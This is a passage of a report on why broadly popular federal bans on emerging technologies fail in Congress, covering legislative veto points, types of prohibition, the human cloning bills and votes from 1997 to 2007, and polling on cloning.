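# Why broadly popular federal bans on emerging technologies fail to pass

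## What a federal ban is and what it takes to pass one

A federal ban on a technology is an act of Congress that makes it unlawful to develop, make, sell or use that technology, with penalties for anyone who does. Several times Congress has tried to ban something most Americans wanted forbidden and has enacted nothing. Human cloning is the clearest case. In the 2001 House debate, all members expressed opposition to cloning a child, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*. In 2007 Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, told the House that there was "universal opposition" to it and that "it should be illegal", according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007*. Members had been introducing bills since March 1997, days after the news that Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, but none became law, according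 to *Part Four* of The New Atlantis's study of cloning. Today no federal statute makes it a crime to clone a child. The same puzzle now applies to the 2026 proposals to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most domains) and to pause work on the most capable AI models.

### From introduction to signature

A veto point is any stage or person whose refusal is enough to stop a bill, and the first is in committee. Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, and the chair decides whether the committee acts on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), so a chair can stop a bill without publicly opposing it. If the chair takes it up, the committee may hold a hearing, where outside witnesses testify,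 and then a markup, where members amend the text and decide by simple majority whether to send it to the full chamber.

Committee markup is a good time to work out what a ban would prohibit. DeGette's 2007 bill did not go through markup. She introduced it one evening and brought it to the floor the next day. Joseph Pitts, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained that there had been "no committee process to determine what the bill actually does". DeGette answered that the committee had held hearings on cloning several years earlier.

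The majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the House floor and on what terms. For a contested bill, they normally ask the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, for a special rule. This is a resolution that sets the time for debate and usually lists the amendments members may offer. The House votes first on the rule and then on the bill, and each needs a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* describes the other route, a fast procedure that the Speaker controls. Suspension limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs two thirds of those voting. Most bills that reach the floor go this way, because most are uncontroversial. Pitts objected that the suspension calendar was for "noncontroversial measures, like naming post offices" and that a cloning bill did not belong there.

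A sponsor who brings up a disputed ban under suspension of the rules gets a vote on one text, with no competing version, but needs many more votes to pass it. If the bill loses, the Speaker can schedule it again or the Rules Committee can bring it back under a special rule, according to *House Practice*, the U.S. House of Representatives' procedural manual. DeGette's bill, which lost 204 to 213 (per the roll-call database Voteview), could have returned either way.

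Senate leaders have far less control. The quick way to bring up a bill is by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. When a senator warns the leader of an objection in advance, which is called placing a hold on the bill, the leader often does not ask for consent. Without unanimous consent, the majority leader moves to proceed to the bill, and senators may normally debate that motion without limit. Prolonging debate to prevent a vote, or threatening to, is a filibuster. Most bills face at least two possible filibusters, one on the motion to proceed and another on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*.

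Cloture is the vote that ends a filibuster. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and it succeeds if three fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, vote for it. An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote. After cloture, the Senate considers the bill for at most 30 more hours, and then a simple majority can pass it. So 41 senators can block a bill without voting against the bill itself. They can vote against starting or ending debate, and tell voters at home that they share the goal but wanted a better text.

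The two chambers must also pass identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. If it doesn't, the chambers trade amended versions or appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise, which each chamber must then accept without changes. It is easier to compromise on the size of a fine than on what makes a technology objectionable. If the House outlawed every cloned human embryo and the Senate outlawed only cloned babies, neither ban would become law until the chambers agreed on one version.

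Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely does, so sponsors usually try to satisfy the White House beforehand. In 2007, Pitts quoted the administration's statement against DeGette's bill while the House was still debating it. A bill must get through all these steps within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. If it doesn't, the sponsor has to start again in the next Congress.

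The table gives the votes that each stage takes if every seat is full and every member votes.

| Stage | Rule | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| House, under a special rule | Simple majority | 218 of 435 |
| House, under suspension of the rules | Two thirds of those voting | 290 of 435 |
| Senate, unanimous consent | No objection | One senator can block |
| Senate, cloture | Three fifths of all senators | 60 of 100 |
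| Senate, final passage | Simple majority | 51 of 100, or 50 and the vice president |
| Veto override | Two thirds of those voting, in each chamber | 290 and 67 |

Unlike the veto override threshold, the 60-vote threshold for cloture is not in the Constitution, and a simple majority of senators can get around it by setting a new precedent, which the press calls the nuclear option. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013 and Republicans for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). The 60-vote threshold still applies to legislation. In the summer of 2026, President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to drop it to pass a voter ID bill, but the majority leader, John Thune, did not have the votes.

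Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027 with 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed for cloture. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party divided over whether to change that rule. To change it, Democrats can lose only five of their own votes, because the vice president would break a tie for the Republicans. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) counts at least four Democrats who oppose abolition. Trump also keeps the veto until January 2029, so until then a ban needs either his acceptance or two thirds of both chambers, with or without the filibuster.

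### Kinds of prohibition

People use "ban" for several legal instruments that differ a good deal in how long they last and whom they bind. Animal testing of cosmetics is a convenient example because the cloning and AI disputes don't depend on it.

Congress could pass a statutory ban making it an offence for anyone to test a cosmetic on an animal. Such a ban has to name the forbidden act, define its terms and set a penalty. DeGette's cloning bill shows the usual form. It would have barred "any person", including government bodies, from performing or attempting human cloning, which it defined as placing a cloned embryo in a uterus or its equivalent. The maximum penalties were ten years in prison and a civil penalty of $10 million or twice the offender's gain, whichever was greater.

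A moratorium would forbid the same tests for five years, for example, or until the health secretary certified that tests on cultured cells worked as well. A sunset clause, which a drafter can attach to any law, automatically repeals one section or the whole act (Duke University, 2022). A moratorium with a fixed end date is much the same as a ban with a sunset clause, and people describe the same bill both ways. In 2001 James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a cloning bill that the Center for Genetics and Society called a ten-year moratorium with an automatic sunset. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute called his later floor version a ban that would sunset after ten years. Opponents of a permanent ban must get a repeal through all the veto points described above, whereas a ban with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters get an extension through them.

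A funding rider might bar any money in this year's spending bill from paying for animal tests of cosmetics. It would bind federal laboratories and anyone who tests with federal grants, but companies could still test with their own money. Riders appeal to sponsors because Congress has to pass spending bills in some form and a rider needs no new criminal law. But riders tend to last only as long as the spending bill does, so supporters must win them again each year. Roll Call's *RFK Jr.’s moves on animal testing spur Capitol Hill action* (2026) reported rival provisions on animal testing in one spending bill. Limits on federal funding are the only federal law on human cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state laws.

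An agency ruling needs no vote in Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might announce that an existing statute requires its permission for such a test, and then grant permission to no one. This is close to a ban for as long as the courts accept the agency's reading of the statute and the agency holds that position, which a later commissioner can drop.

Licensing allows an activity only for those who meet certain conditions. For example, a laboratory could test on animals if it showed that no other method would work. The fewer applicants who qualify, the closer licensing comes to a ban. Registration is weaker than licensing because the laboratory only has to report what it is doing. Greenwood's 2001 proposal would have banned using cloning to start a pregnancy and required scientists who used cloning in research to register with the Department of Health and Human Services.

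### What a ban reaches

Bans also differ in what they forbid. In the cosmetics example, a ban on a technique might outlaw putting test substances in rabbits' eyes. Inspectors could enforce it easily because they would only need to see what a laboratory does, but it would leave every other animal test legal and would also stop eye tests for medicines. A ban on a purpose would outlaw any animal test that a company runs in order to sell a cosmetic. Tests for medicines would stay legal, but prosecutors would have to prove why somebody ran a test. A ban on a product would outlaw selling cosmetics that a maker had tested on animals. It would cover foreign firms that sell in the United States, but the testing itself would stay legal.

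Cloning bills used all of these, and the choice among them decides which laboratories can stay open. The technique is somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), in which scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg after removing or disabling the egg's own. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican who was the leading sponsor of a ban on all human cloning, told the House in 2007 that under his approach the crime was creating an embryo by SCNT, whatever the scientist meant to do with it. Greenwood's version forbade using the technology "with the intent to initiate a pregnancy", which is a ban on a purpose. Weldon's 2001 bill also forbade shipping or receiving the product of cloning. DeGette's forbade this only for someone who knew the product was meant for implantation, which made the ban on a product partly a ban on a purpose.

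A federal ban can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute or leave courts to infer it (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023, *Federal Preemption*). A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, as the Clean Water Act does for pollution standards (ChangeLab Solutions), but a federal ceiling does not. There is no federal statute on cloning to displace state laws, which were the only framework when *State Laws on Human Cloning* (Feder 2003) surveyed them for Congress.

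### What counts as failure

In this report, a ban has failed if most of the public supported it and serious sponsors pushed it, but it did not become law. A serious sponsor is a member of Congress who tries to move the bill and has some means of doing so, such as a seat on the right committee or partners in the other party. This excludes the many bills that members introduce only to make a point. A ban that becomes law as part of a larger bill has not failed, but a ban has failed if its sponsors got only a funding rider, though the rider may have given them much of what they wanted.

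A bill can fail in Congress without losing a vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the bill, and that many bills already on the calendar never come to the floor. Leaders have little reason to schedule a vote they expect to lose. Bills therefore mostly fail because Congress doesn't act on them, and a count of floor defeats would leave out most of the failures. A bill to ease the cannabis industry's access to banks is not a ban, but it shows the same pattern. It has passed the House seven times and never advanced in the Senate, as Law360's *Congress Members Reintroduce Cannabis Banking Bill Again* reported in June 2026. The House also passed a ban on cloning in 2001, but the Senate "never held a vote", as a speaker recalled in the Congressional Record in 2003.

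Failure in this sense also does not mean that the members who stopped a bill were wrong, or that they favoured what it would have banned. Some thought the particular ban was worse than no ban. Pitts said he would vote for DeGette's bill if it did what its title promised.

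## The human cloning bills in Congress since 1997

### One technique for two purposes

Nearly every cloning bill has been about somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), the technique that Scottish scientists used to make Dolly the sheep. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or a sperm. In humans, its nucleus holds the full set of 46 chromosomes. An egg and a sperm hold 23 each and normally combine them at fertilisation. SCNT provides the full set without a sperm.

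The scientist replaces the egg's nucleus with that of a somatic cell, often by fusing the whole cell with the emptied egg. A chemical or electrical stimulus then starts the egg dividing. If development succeeds, after about five days it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of roughly a hundred cells with a clump inside that can give rise to every tissue of the body. The blastocyst's chromosomes are copies of the somatic cell donor's. The egg also contributes a little DNA in its mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

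Up to this point, the procedure is the same for research and reproductive cloning. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, the scientist takes the blastocyst apart for its stem cells, hoping to grow tissue that the patient's immune system will accept. In reproductive cloning, a doctor puts the blastocyst into a uterus to produce a child. John Ensign, a Nevada Republican and a veterinarian, told the Senate that Dolly came from "the same, exact technology" as research cloning, according to the Congressional Record's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2002).

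Congress has considered two kinds of bill. A total ban would forbid making a cloned human embryo for any purpose. A narrow ban would forbid only reproductive cloning, usually by making it a crime to put a cloned embryo into a uterus. Supporters of a total ban would not accept a law that let laboratories make embryos for research that destroys them, and supporters of a narrow ban would not give up that research.

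The technique was very inefficient. Sam Brownback, the Kansas Republican who led the campaign for a total ban in the Senate, pointed out in the same debate that Dolly's makers had fused 277 cells with eggs to get fewer than 30 blastocysts and one lamb. Nobody had yet managed research cloning with human cells at the time of any of the votes described below. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk announced in 2005 that he had made stem cells from cloned embryos matched to particular patients, but his university found that he had fabricated the results, as Johnson and Williams (2006) reported to Congress in *Human Cloning*. The first successful experiments came in 2013, in Oregon, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

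### Dolly, Richard Seed and the Senate vote of 1998

After the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning human beings and called on Congress to act. His bioethics commission recommended a five-year moratorium on cloning to create a child. Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first House bill in early March. It set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and never came to a vote.

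Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he meant to clone a human. Senator Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, warned that a "rogue scientist in Chicago" might start within months. Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, replied that Seed had no training in biology or medicine, no laboratory and no investors, and that the bank had recently foreclosed on his home.

Three bills followed within about two weeks. In late January 1998, Ben Nighthorse Campbell, a Colorado Republican, proposed a ban on cloning for research, therapy or pregnancy, again with a $5,000 civil penalty. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced a narrow ban with Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts. It would have prohibited implanting a cloned embryo, protected research cloning and expired after ten years. The New Atlantis gives its penalty as a $1 million fine, while Lisa Seachrist, reporting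 for BioWorld at the time, gave $250,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence.

The third bill was S. 1601, a total ban that Bond sponsored with Bill Frist of Tennessee, the Senate's only physician, and Judd Gregg of New Hampshire. Anyone who tried to make a human embryo by SCNT would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill would also have created a commission of 25 scientists, ethicists and lay people to consider cloning and later technologies. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, wanted to pass it before the Presidents' Day recess, so he brought it to the floor without a committee hearing. Feinstein objected and began a filibuster on the motion to proceed.

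The Senate voted on cloture on 11 February 1998, about a week after Bond introduced the bill. The motion failed by 42 to 54, 18 votes short of the 60 it needed. All 42 votes in favour came from Republicans. Going by the names in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, 42 Democrats and 12 Republicans (Seachrist counted 11) voted against. One Republican and three Democrats were absent, but even with all four of their votes the motion would have fallen 14 short.

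Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, one of the Republicans who voted with the Democrats, called replicating a human being immoral. But his daughter Julie had diabetes, and the Juvenile Diabetes Foundation had told him that the bill would stop stem cell research that might lead to a treatment. He wanted doctors to explain the bill's effects in committee. Connie Mack of Florida had lost his father, mother and brother to cancer, and he, his wife and their daughter had all had the disease. "We are all against human cloning," he said, and he asked senators not to vote for the bill just to put their opposition on record. He cited letters from 27 Nobel laureates and from 71 patient groups and scientific organisations. William Roth of Delaware, who said he supported a federal ban without reservation, objected to the rush and thought there was time for hearings because the Food and Drug Administration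 (FDA) had already claimed authority over cloning.

All three men cited the lack of hearings as a reason, as did several Democrats. Joseph Biden and Robert Byrd said that they opposed cloning a human being but that the Senate had not examined this bill. Bond answered that the Senate had held hearings on cloning the year before and that the choice would be no clearer in three or six months. He also said he, Frist and Gregg had asked their opponents how to tighten the text and had received no suggestions.

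Some senators who voted for cloture had doubts about the bill. Orrin Hatch of Utah, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had sent Frist a list of questions about what research the bill would prohibit, and complained that the bill should have gone through his committee. Slade Gorton of Washington was unsure whether the Senate should close off the research. Both voted yes because they wanted the debate to continue. So the 42 votes for cloture probably overstate the support for a total ban in 1998.

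Some senators later changed positions. Campbell voted against cloture, although his own bill from two weeks earlier had also covered research. In 2001 he introduced a ban on reproductive cloning only. Hatch became the best-known Republican sponsor of a narrow ban. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat who voted against cloture in 1998, became Brownback's partner on the total ban.

After the vote, the two main bills went to different committees, Bond's to Judiciary because it had criminal penalties, and Feinstein and Kennedy's to Labor and Human Resources. Neither came back to the floor. The biotechnology industry had officially supported the narrow ban but made no effort to pass it once the total ban was defeated, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*.

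### The House votes of July 2001

Human cloning drew attention again at the turn of 2001, when two groups announced that they would try to clone a child. The leader of one, a religious figure, said that scientists from another planet had told him to do it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover*. Members of Congress introduced twelve different cloning bills over the next two years, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Legislative Updates*. Seven would have banned only reproductive cloning, and five would have banned research cloning as well.

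Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced his total ban in the House on 26 April 2001, the same day Brownback introduced a companion bill in the Senate. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced his ten-year narrow ban in June. Three House subcommittees held hearings that spring. Weldon reintroduced his bill in July as H.R. 2505, with small changes. A Judiciary subcommittee marked it up on 19 July, and the full committee approved it 18 to 11 on 24 July. Greenwood's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and got no further than a subcommittee.

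The House debated Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001. Members who wanted to keep research cloning legal first tried to defeat the special rule for the debate, and lost 188 to 239. Greenwood then offered his own bill as a substitute for the whole text, which failed 178 to 249. Next Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, moved to send the bill back to committee with instructions to rewrite it along Greenwood's lines. That failed 175 to 251. The House then passed the total ban 265 to 162, with President Bush's support.

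In the vote on passage, 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and 2 independents voted yes, and 143 Democrats and 19 Republicans voted no. The Center for Genetics and Society found that most of the 63 Democrats came from conservative southern and western districts or from blue-collar districts in the North and East. It counted 12 liberals among them, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights.

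*Human Cloning Ban*, a table by the anti-abortion group Human Life Action, gives every member's position on all four votes. Twenty members, 13 Democrats and 7 Republicans, voted for Greenwood's narrow ban and then, after it lost, for Weldon's total ban. Only four voted against both: the Democrats Peter DeFazio, William Delahunt and Marcy Kaptur, and the Republican Ron Paul. So 423 of the 427 members who voted that day supported at least one bill that would have made it a crime to clone a child.

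### The Senate in 2001 and 2002

By the time Weldon's bill reached the Senate, Democrats controlled the chamber and Tom Daschle of South Dakota decided what came to the floor. Nothing happened until 25 November 2001, when a small company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had made preliminary attempts to clone a human embryo for stem cells. Brownback then asked for a six-month moratorium on all human cloning. Daschle would not schedule it, so Republicans looked for a bill already moving through the Senate to attach it to.

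Supporters of a moratorium on human cloning chose to attach it to H.R. 10, a pension bill that the Senate was using to change railroad workers' retirement benefits. Lott, now minority leader, offered an amendment that combined the moratorium with a large energy bill, which included oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the point of combining them was to "pick up supporters" (California Healthline, *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*). Daschle said that in all his years he could not recall "a more unusual marriage of issues" (Congressional Record, *State of Play*, 2001).

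On 3 December the Senate rejected cloture on Lott's amendment by 1 to 94. George Allen of Virginia cast the only yes vote. Lott and Brownback had both signed the cloture motion but voted against it. Lott had withdrawn his support minutes before the vote, as Maureen Lorenzetti reported for OGJ Online, an oil industry news service. The Republicans gave up after it became clear that they did not have 60 votes and after Daschle repeated a promise to schedule a cloning bill early in 2002, according to BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001). The 94 votes are therefore almost no evidence of what senators thought of a moratorium.

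The Senate's cloture rule makes it hard to add a ban to an unrelated bill. Once the Senate invokes cloture on a bill, senators can consider only germane amendments, meaning those closely tied to the bill's subject. Minutes after the 1 to 94 vote, the Senate invoked cloture on the railroad bill itself by 81 to 15. Daschle then raised a point of order that Lott's amendment was not germane, and the presiding officer upheld it. This removed the moratorium without a separate vote on it, as the Congressional Record's *Comprehensive Retirement Security and Pension Reform Act of 2001* (2001) shows.

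Senate committees held four hearings on cloning between December 2001 and March 2002, and by May the rival bills had taken their final form. On 28 January Brownback introduced S. 1899, which matched the House bill, with Landrieu as his main Democratic partner. On 1 May Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced S. 2439, a narrow ban that would also have put research cloning under federal rules on ethical review and informed consent. Feinstein, Kennedy, Tom Harkin of Iowa and Hatch joined him. Daschle moved the promised vote from February to June, according to the National Catholic Register's *Cloning Ban Supporters Say Senate Must Act Now*.

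Nobody knows how that vote would have gone. In late March both bills seemed to be a few votes short of a majority, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In June the Los Angeles Times reported 42 senators for the total ban and nearly 60 for the narrow ban, but both figures came from people with a stake in the outcome, the first from an activist who supported the total ban and the second from Daschle. The New York Times found the Senate roughly evenly divided over the total ban that month, with about 12 senators undecided. No roll call ever tested these counts, but Brownback was well short of 60 votes in all of them.

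The negotiations collapsed on 12 June 2002 over the order of the votes. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reports that Daschle offered to take up Brownback's bill first and the narrow ban last, with no amendments, because he wanted the final vote on the version he believed most senators supported. Brownback feared that if his own bill lost, its supporters would vote for the narrow ban to pass some restriction. He said he would accept Daschle's order if senators could amend the narrow ban, but Daschle refused.

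Brownback had reason for that fear. The House had voted in the reverse order, on the narrow ban first and the total ban last, and about one in nine supporters of the losing narrow ban then voted for the total ban. The same share of Brownback's 42 supporters would have been four or five senators, which could have carried the narrow ban past 60 votes if Daschle's count was right. The House would still have had to accept it, after rejecting a very similar ban a year before.

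Each side also floated a compromise that month. Specter and Harkin considered adding more regulation of research cloning to their bills. Brownback told Republican colleagues that he might ask for a two-year moratorium because he did not think he had the votes for a permanent ban. On the day the talks failed, Ari Fleischer, the president's spokesman, said that Bush opposed all forms of cloning and would not support the compromise, as UPI (2002) reported.

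The next day Brownback tried to amend another unrelated bill, S. 2600, which provided federal support for terrorism insurance. His amendment would have barred the Patent Office from granting patents on human organisms at any stage of development, living organisms made by human cloning, or processes of human cloning, but it would not have banned cloning itself. He told the Senate that the office was already rejecting such applications under the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery, and that three were pending. On 18 June the Senate voted 65 to 31 to invoke cloture on the insurance bill. The patent amendment then fell on a point of order because it was not germane, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Cloning Amendment Thwarted in Senate*. The Senate passed the insurance bill the same day by 84 to 14, according to Russo's *Cloning ban delayed*.

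Daschle said he had met his obligation and had no plans to bring cloning up again. Lott agreed that Daschle had met it and wanted to move on to the defence bill. In July the President's Council on Bioethics, which had spent its first six months on the question, recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning without dissent. Ten members favoured a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven favoured allowing it under regulation. The Senate took no further action on cloning before that Congress ended.

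### The House votes of 2003 and 2007

Weldon and Greenwood tried again in February 2003, and on the 27th the House reached the same results as in 2001. It rejected Greenwood's substitute by 174 to 231 and a motion to recommit by 164 to 237, then passed Weldon's total ban, now H.R. 534, by 241 to 155. The ban received 24 fewer votes than in 2001, mostly because fewer members were present, and its share of the votes cast fell only from 62 to 61 per cent.

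Republicans now controlled both chambers, Bush had said he would sign a total ban, and Senate Majority Leader Frist had co-sponsored S. 1601 five years earlier. Even so, the Senate did not vote on a cloning bill. Supporters of a total ban now controlled the schedule but still lacked 60 votes. Weldon and Brownback reintroduced their bill in 2005 and 2007, and it made even less progress. Hatch repeatedly introduced narrow bans, which drew significant support from Senate Democrats but did not get a vote either.

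After Democrats won control of the House in the 2006 elections, a narrow ban came up for the first time as its own bill rather than as an amendment. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, took the bill, H.R. 2560, to the floor on 6 June 2007 under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. It failed 204 to 213, 74 votes short of the 278 it needed. (ProPublica's *House Vote 439* incorrectly gives the margin as 75.) If all 15 absent members had voted yes, the bill would have had 219 votes and needed 288.

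The bill fell short of even a simple majority, so the fast procedure was not the only reason it failed. Under a special rule, DeGette would have needed 209 of the 417 votes, five more than she got. She might have found them, because some members had objected to the lack of a markup, and a slower route would have met that complaint. But a special rule would also have given opponents a chance to offer the total ban, which the House had passed twice, as a substitute.

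The table gives the party split on each of the five main House votes. The figures for 2001 come from Human Life Action's table, and those for 2003 from ProPublica's *House Vote 39* and *House Vote 37*. Independents account for the small differences between the party columns and the totals.

| Vote | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban, 2001 (Weldon) | 200–19 | 63–143 | 265–162 |
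| Total ban, 2003 (Weldon) | 198–16 | 42–139 | 241–155 |
| Narrow ban, 2001 (Greenwood) | 25–194 | 153–53 | 178–249 |
| Narrow ban, 2003 (Greenwood) | 23–195 | 151–35 | 174–231 |
| Narrow ban, 2007 (DeGette) | 14–182 | 190–31 | 204–213 |

Over these six years the parties moved further apart. Democratic support for a narrow ban rose from 74 per cent of those voting in 2001 to 81 per cent in 2003 and 86 per cent in 2007, while Republican support fell from 11 per cent to 7. The share of Democrats voting for a total ban dropped from 31 to 23 per cent between 2001 and 2003. Some of the shift may come from differences between the narrow bans, since Greenwood's had a ten-year sunset and a registration scheme and DeGette's did not, and from the different procedure used in 2007. But the number of members who crossed party lines fell on both kinds of bill.

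### After 2007

DeGette's bill was the last cloning ban to get a vote in either chamber, according to The New Atlantis. In 2009 Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who had voted for Weldon's bill in 2001, introduced a total ban. Sixty Republicans and only two other Democrats co-sponsored it, and it did not reach the floor. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, introduced another total ban in May 2013, the year of the first successful human cloning experiments in Oregon. It is the most recent bill that The New Atlantis lists.

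No federal ban on human cloning has become law since 1997. As of December 2026, the only federal restrictions are the funding limits and the FDA's claim that nobody may try to clone a human being without its permission. The House has passed a total ban twice but never a narrow one, and the Senate has never voted on passing either.

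## What broad public support does and does not achieve in Congress

It is roughly true that most Americans want a ban on cloning a child and that members of Congress follow public opinion on the issue. Congress has still not passed a ban, because Americans agreed much more in opposing the act than in supporting any law against it, and because a Senate majority in favour of a law is often too small to pass it.

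### Support for a principle and support for a bill

Few poll questions get answers as one-sided as those on human cloning. Joseph Carroll of the polling company Gallup later reported that 88 per cent of Americans said cloning a human would be morally wrong in February 1997, the month Dolly the cloned sheep was announced. Gallup has repeated the moral question almost every May since 2001, when 88 per cent called human cloning wrong and 7 per cent called it acceptable. In May 2026, 86 per cent called it wrong and 9 per cent acceptable. The share calling it acceptable peaked at 16 per cent in 2018.

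People who think an act is wrong don't always want a law against it. In April 2002, according to Gallup's *America: Reproductive Cloning* (2002), 53 per cent of respondents favoured "a law that would prohibit the cloning of human beings" and 40 per cent opposed it. When Gallup offered "unsure" as an answer, support fell to 39 per cent, with 36 per cent opposed. Yet about two weeks later 90 per cent told Gallup (2002) that they opposed cloning meant to produce a human birth. Some of the people who opposed cloning but didn't support the law may have been thinking of medical research. Others may have been confused by a question in which "favor" meant being against cloning.

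*Cloning Study* (2001), by another polling company, Ipsos, asked people to choose between a complete ban on research into human cloning, a ban on cloning "full-grown humans" that still allowed research on cloned embryos, and no restriction. In June 2001, 42 per cent chose the complete ban, 39 per cent the narrower one and 17 per cent no restriction. By early December the figures were 33, 39 and 21. Large majorities wanted some ban both times, but neither version had the support of half the public, so a member of Congress could vote against a bill for either one and still claim to side with most Americans.

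Support for research cloning depended heavily on how pollsters described it. The table shows five questions from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Detailed Survey Results*, all asked within nine months.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | What the question described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research | Therapeutic cloning research to produce stem cells for treating life-threatening diseases | 68% | 26% |
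| November 2001 | CNN, USA Today and Gallup | Cloning that is not meant to produce a birth but to aid medical research | 54% | 41% |
| May 2002 | Gallup | Cloning human cells from adults for medical research | 51% | 44% |
| May 2002 | Gallup | Cloning human embryos for medical research | 34% | 61% |
| August 2001 | ABC News and Beliefnet | Cloning for medical treatments, after an explanation that scientists would take cells from a cloned embryo | 33% | 63% |

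Support was much lower when the question mentioned an embryo. Both Gallup questions came from the same May 2002 survey and could describe the same experiment, since research cloning makes an embryo from an adult's cell.

The first question in the table came from a coalition lobbying for research cloning, and its interviewers also read out a list of diseases that the research might treat. At about the same time, Americans to Ban Cloning commissioned its own poll. Its question mentioned President Bush's opposition and described research cloning as making embryos "for the purpose of destroying them". On that wording, 63 per cent agreed with Bush. Each side could show senators a majority of more than 60 per cent. Levin (2008) found the same pattern in the dispute over stem cell funding, where patient groups cited support from seven in ten Americans and the Catholic bishops cited opposition from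 six in ten. Most of the polling, he wrote, consisted of single yes-or-no questions.

Opinion on research cloning also changed. In Virginia Commonwealth University polls listed in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Summary of Public Opinion Polls*, 36 per cent of respondents in 2003 said it was morally acceptable to use cloning technology to develop new treatments, and 53 per cent said it was not. By 2010, 55 per cent said it was acceptable and 40 per cent said it was not, while about 80 per cent still opposed allowing the cloning or genetic alteration of humans. The public had moved closer to the position behind the narrow ban, but mostly after Congress had stopped voting on cloning.

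Members of Congress also divided by party far more than voters did. In May 2002 about 60 per cent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike told Gallup that they opposed cloning embryos for research. The year before, 91 per cent of House Republicans and 31 per cent of House Democrats had voted for the total ban. In an Ipsos poll in December 2001, 38 per cent of Republicans and 25 per cent of Democrats chose the complete ban, a much smaller gap than in the House. Churchgoing and views on abortion divided the public more than party did. Half of people who called themselves "pro-choice" favoured cloning embryos for research, compared with a fifth of those who called themselves "pro-life".

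### Strong opinions and low urgency

A member of Congress has to consider both how many people hold a view and how many will vote, give money or campaign because of it. Cloning polls measured opinion well but were poor at measuring whether people would act on it. In July 2001 the polling firm Zogby found that 82 per cent of Americans were strongly opposed to cloning human beings, but people can tell an interviewer they feel strongly without intending to do anything about it. The advocacy group Americans to Ban Cloning did ask about voting, and 60 per cent of respondents said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported legal cloning of human embryos "for medical experimentation", while 21 per cent said more likely. This is weak evidence, because the group chose the wording and because many issues look decisive when a pollster asks about them one at a time.

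It was also hard to make a cloning ban seem urgent. On 10 February 1998, the day before the cloture vote, Senator Edward Kennedy told the Senate that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow". He said serious scientists did not want to clone a person and that nobody yet could. The Center for Genetics and Society thinks this argument mattered because few senators saw a pressing need for a law, and they would have needed strong motivation to overcome their disagreement over research.

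Kennedy was right about the science, as it took another 15 years for anyone to get stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The argument also suited his effort to stop the total ban. But it applied just as well to the narrow ban he had sponsored with Dianne Feinstein, and once the total ban had failed, nobody made the Senate take up theirs.

Low urgency explains why a ban failed in 1998 better than it explains why one failed in 2002. After two groups announced plans to clone a child, few people in Congress still called it a distant prospect, and the House passed a ban within months, but the Senate did not. As far as anyone knows, no woman had yet given birth to a cloned child. Most Americans therefore already had the outcome they wanted without a law, and voters had no victim to point to and no particular reason to punish a senator for doing nothing.

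### Whether policy follows opinion

House members followed public opinion on the narrow question of cloning a child. All but four of those who voted in 2001 supported at least one bill to make it a crime. For proposals in general, the best-known evidence comes from a 2014 analysis by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. He estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among the "affluent", those at the 90th percentile. He and his assistants then checked whether the change happened within four years.

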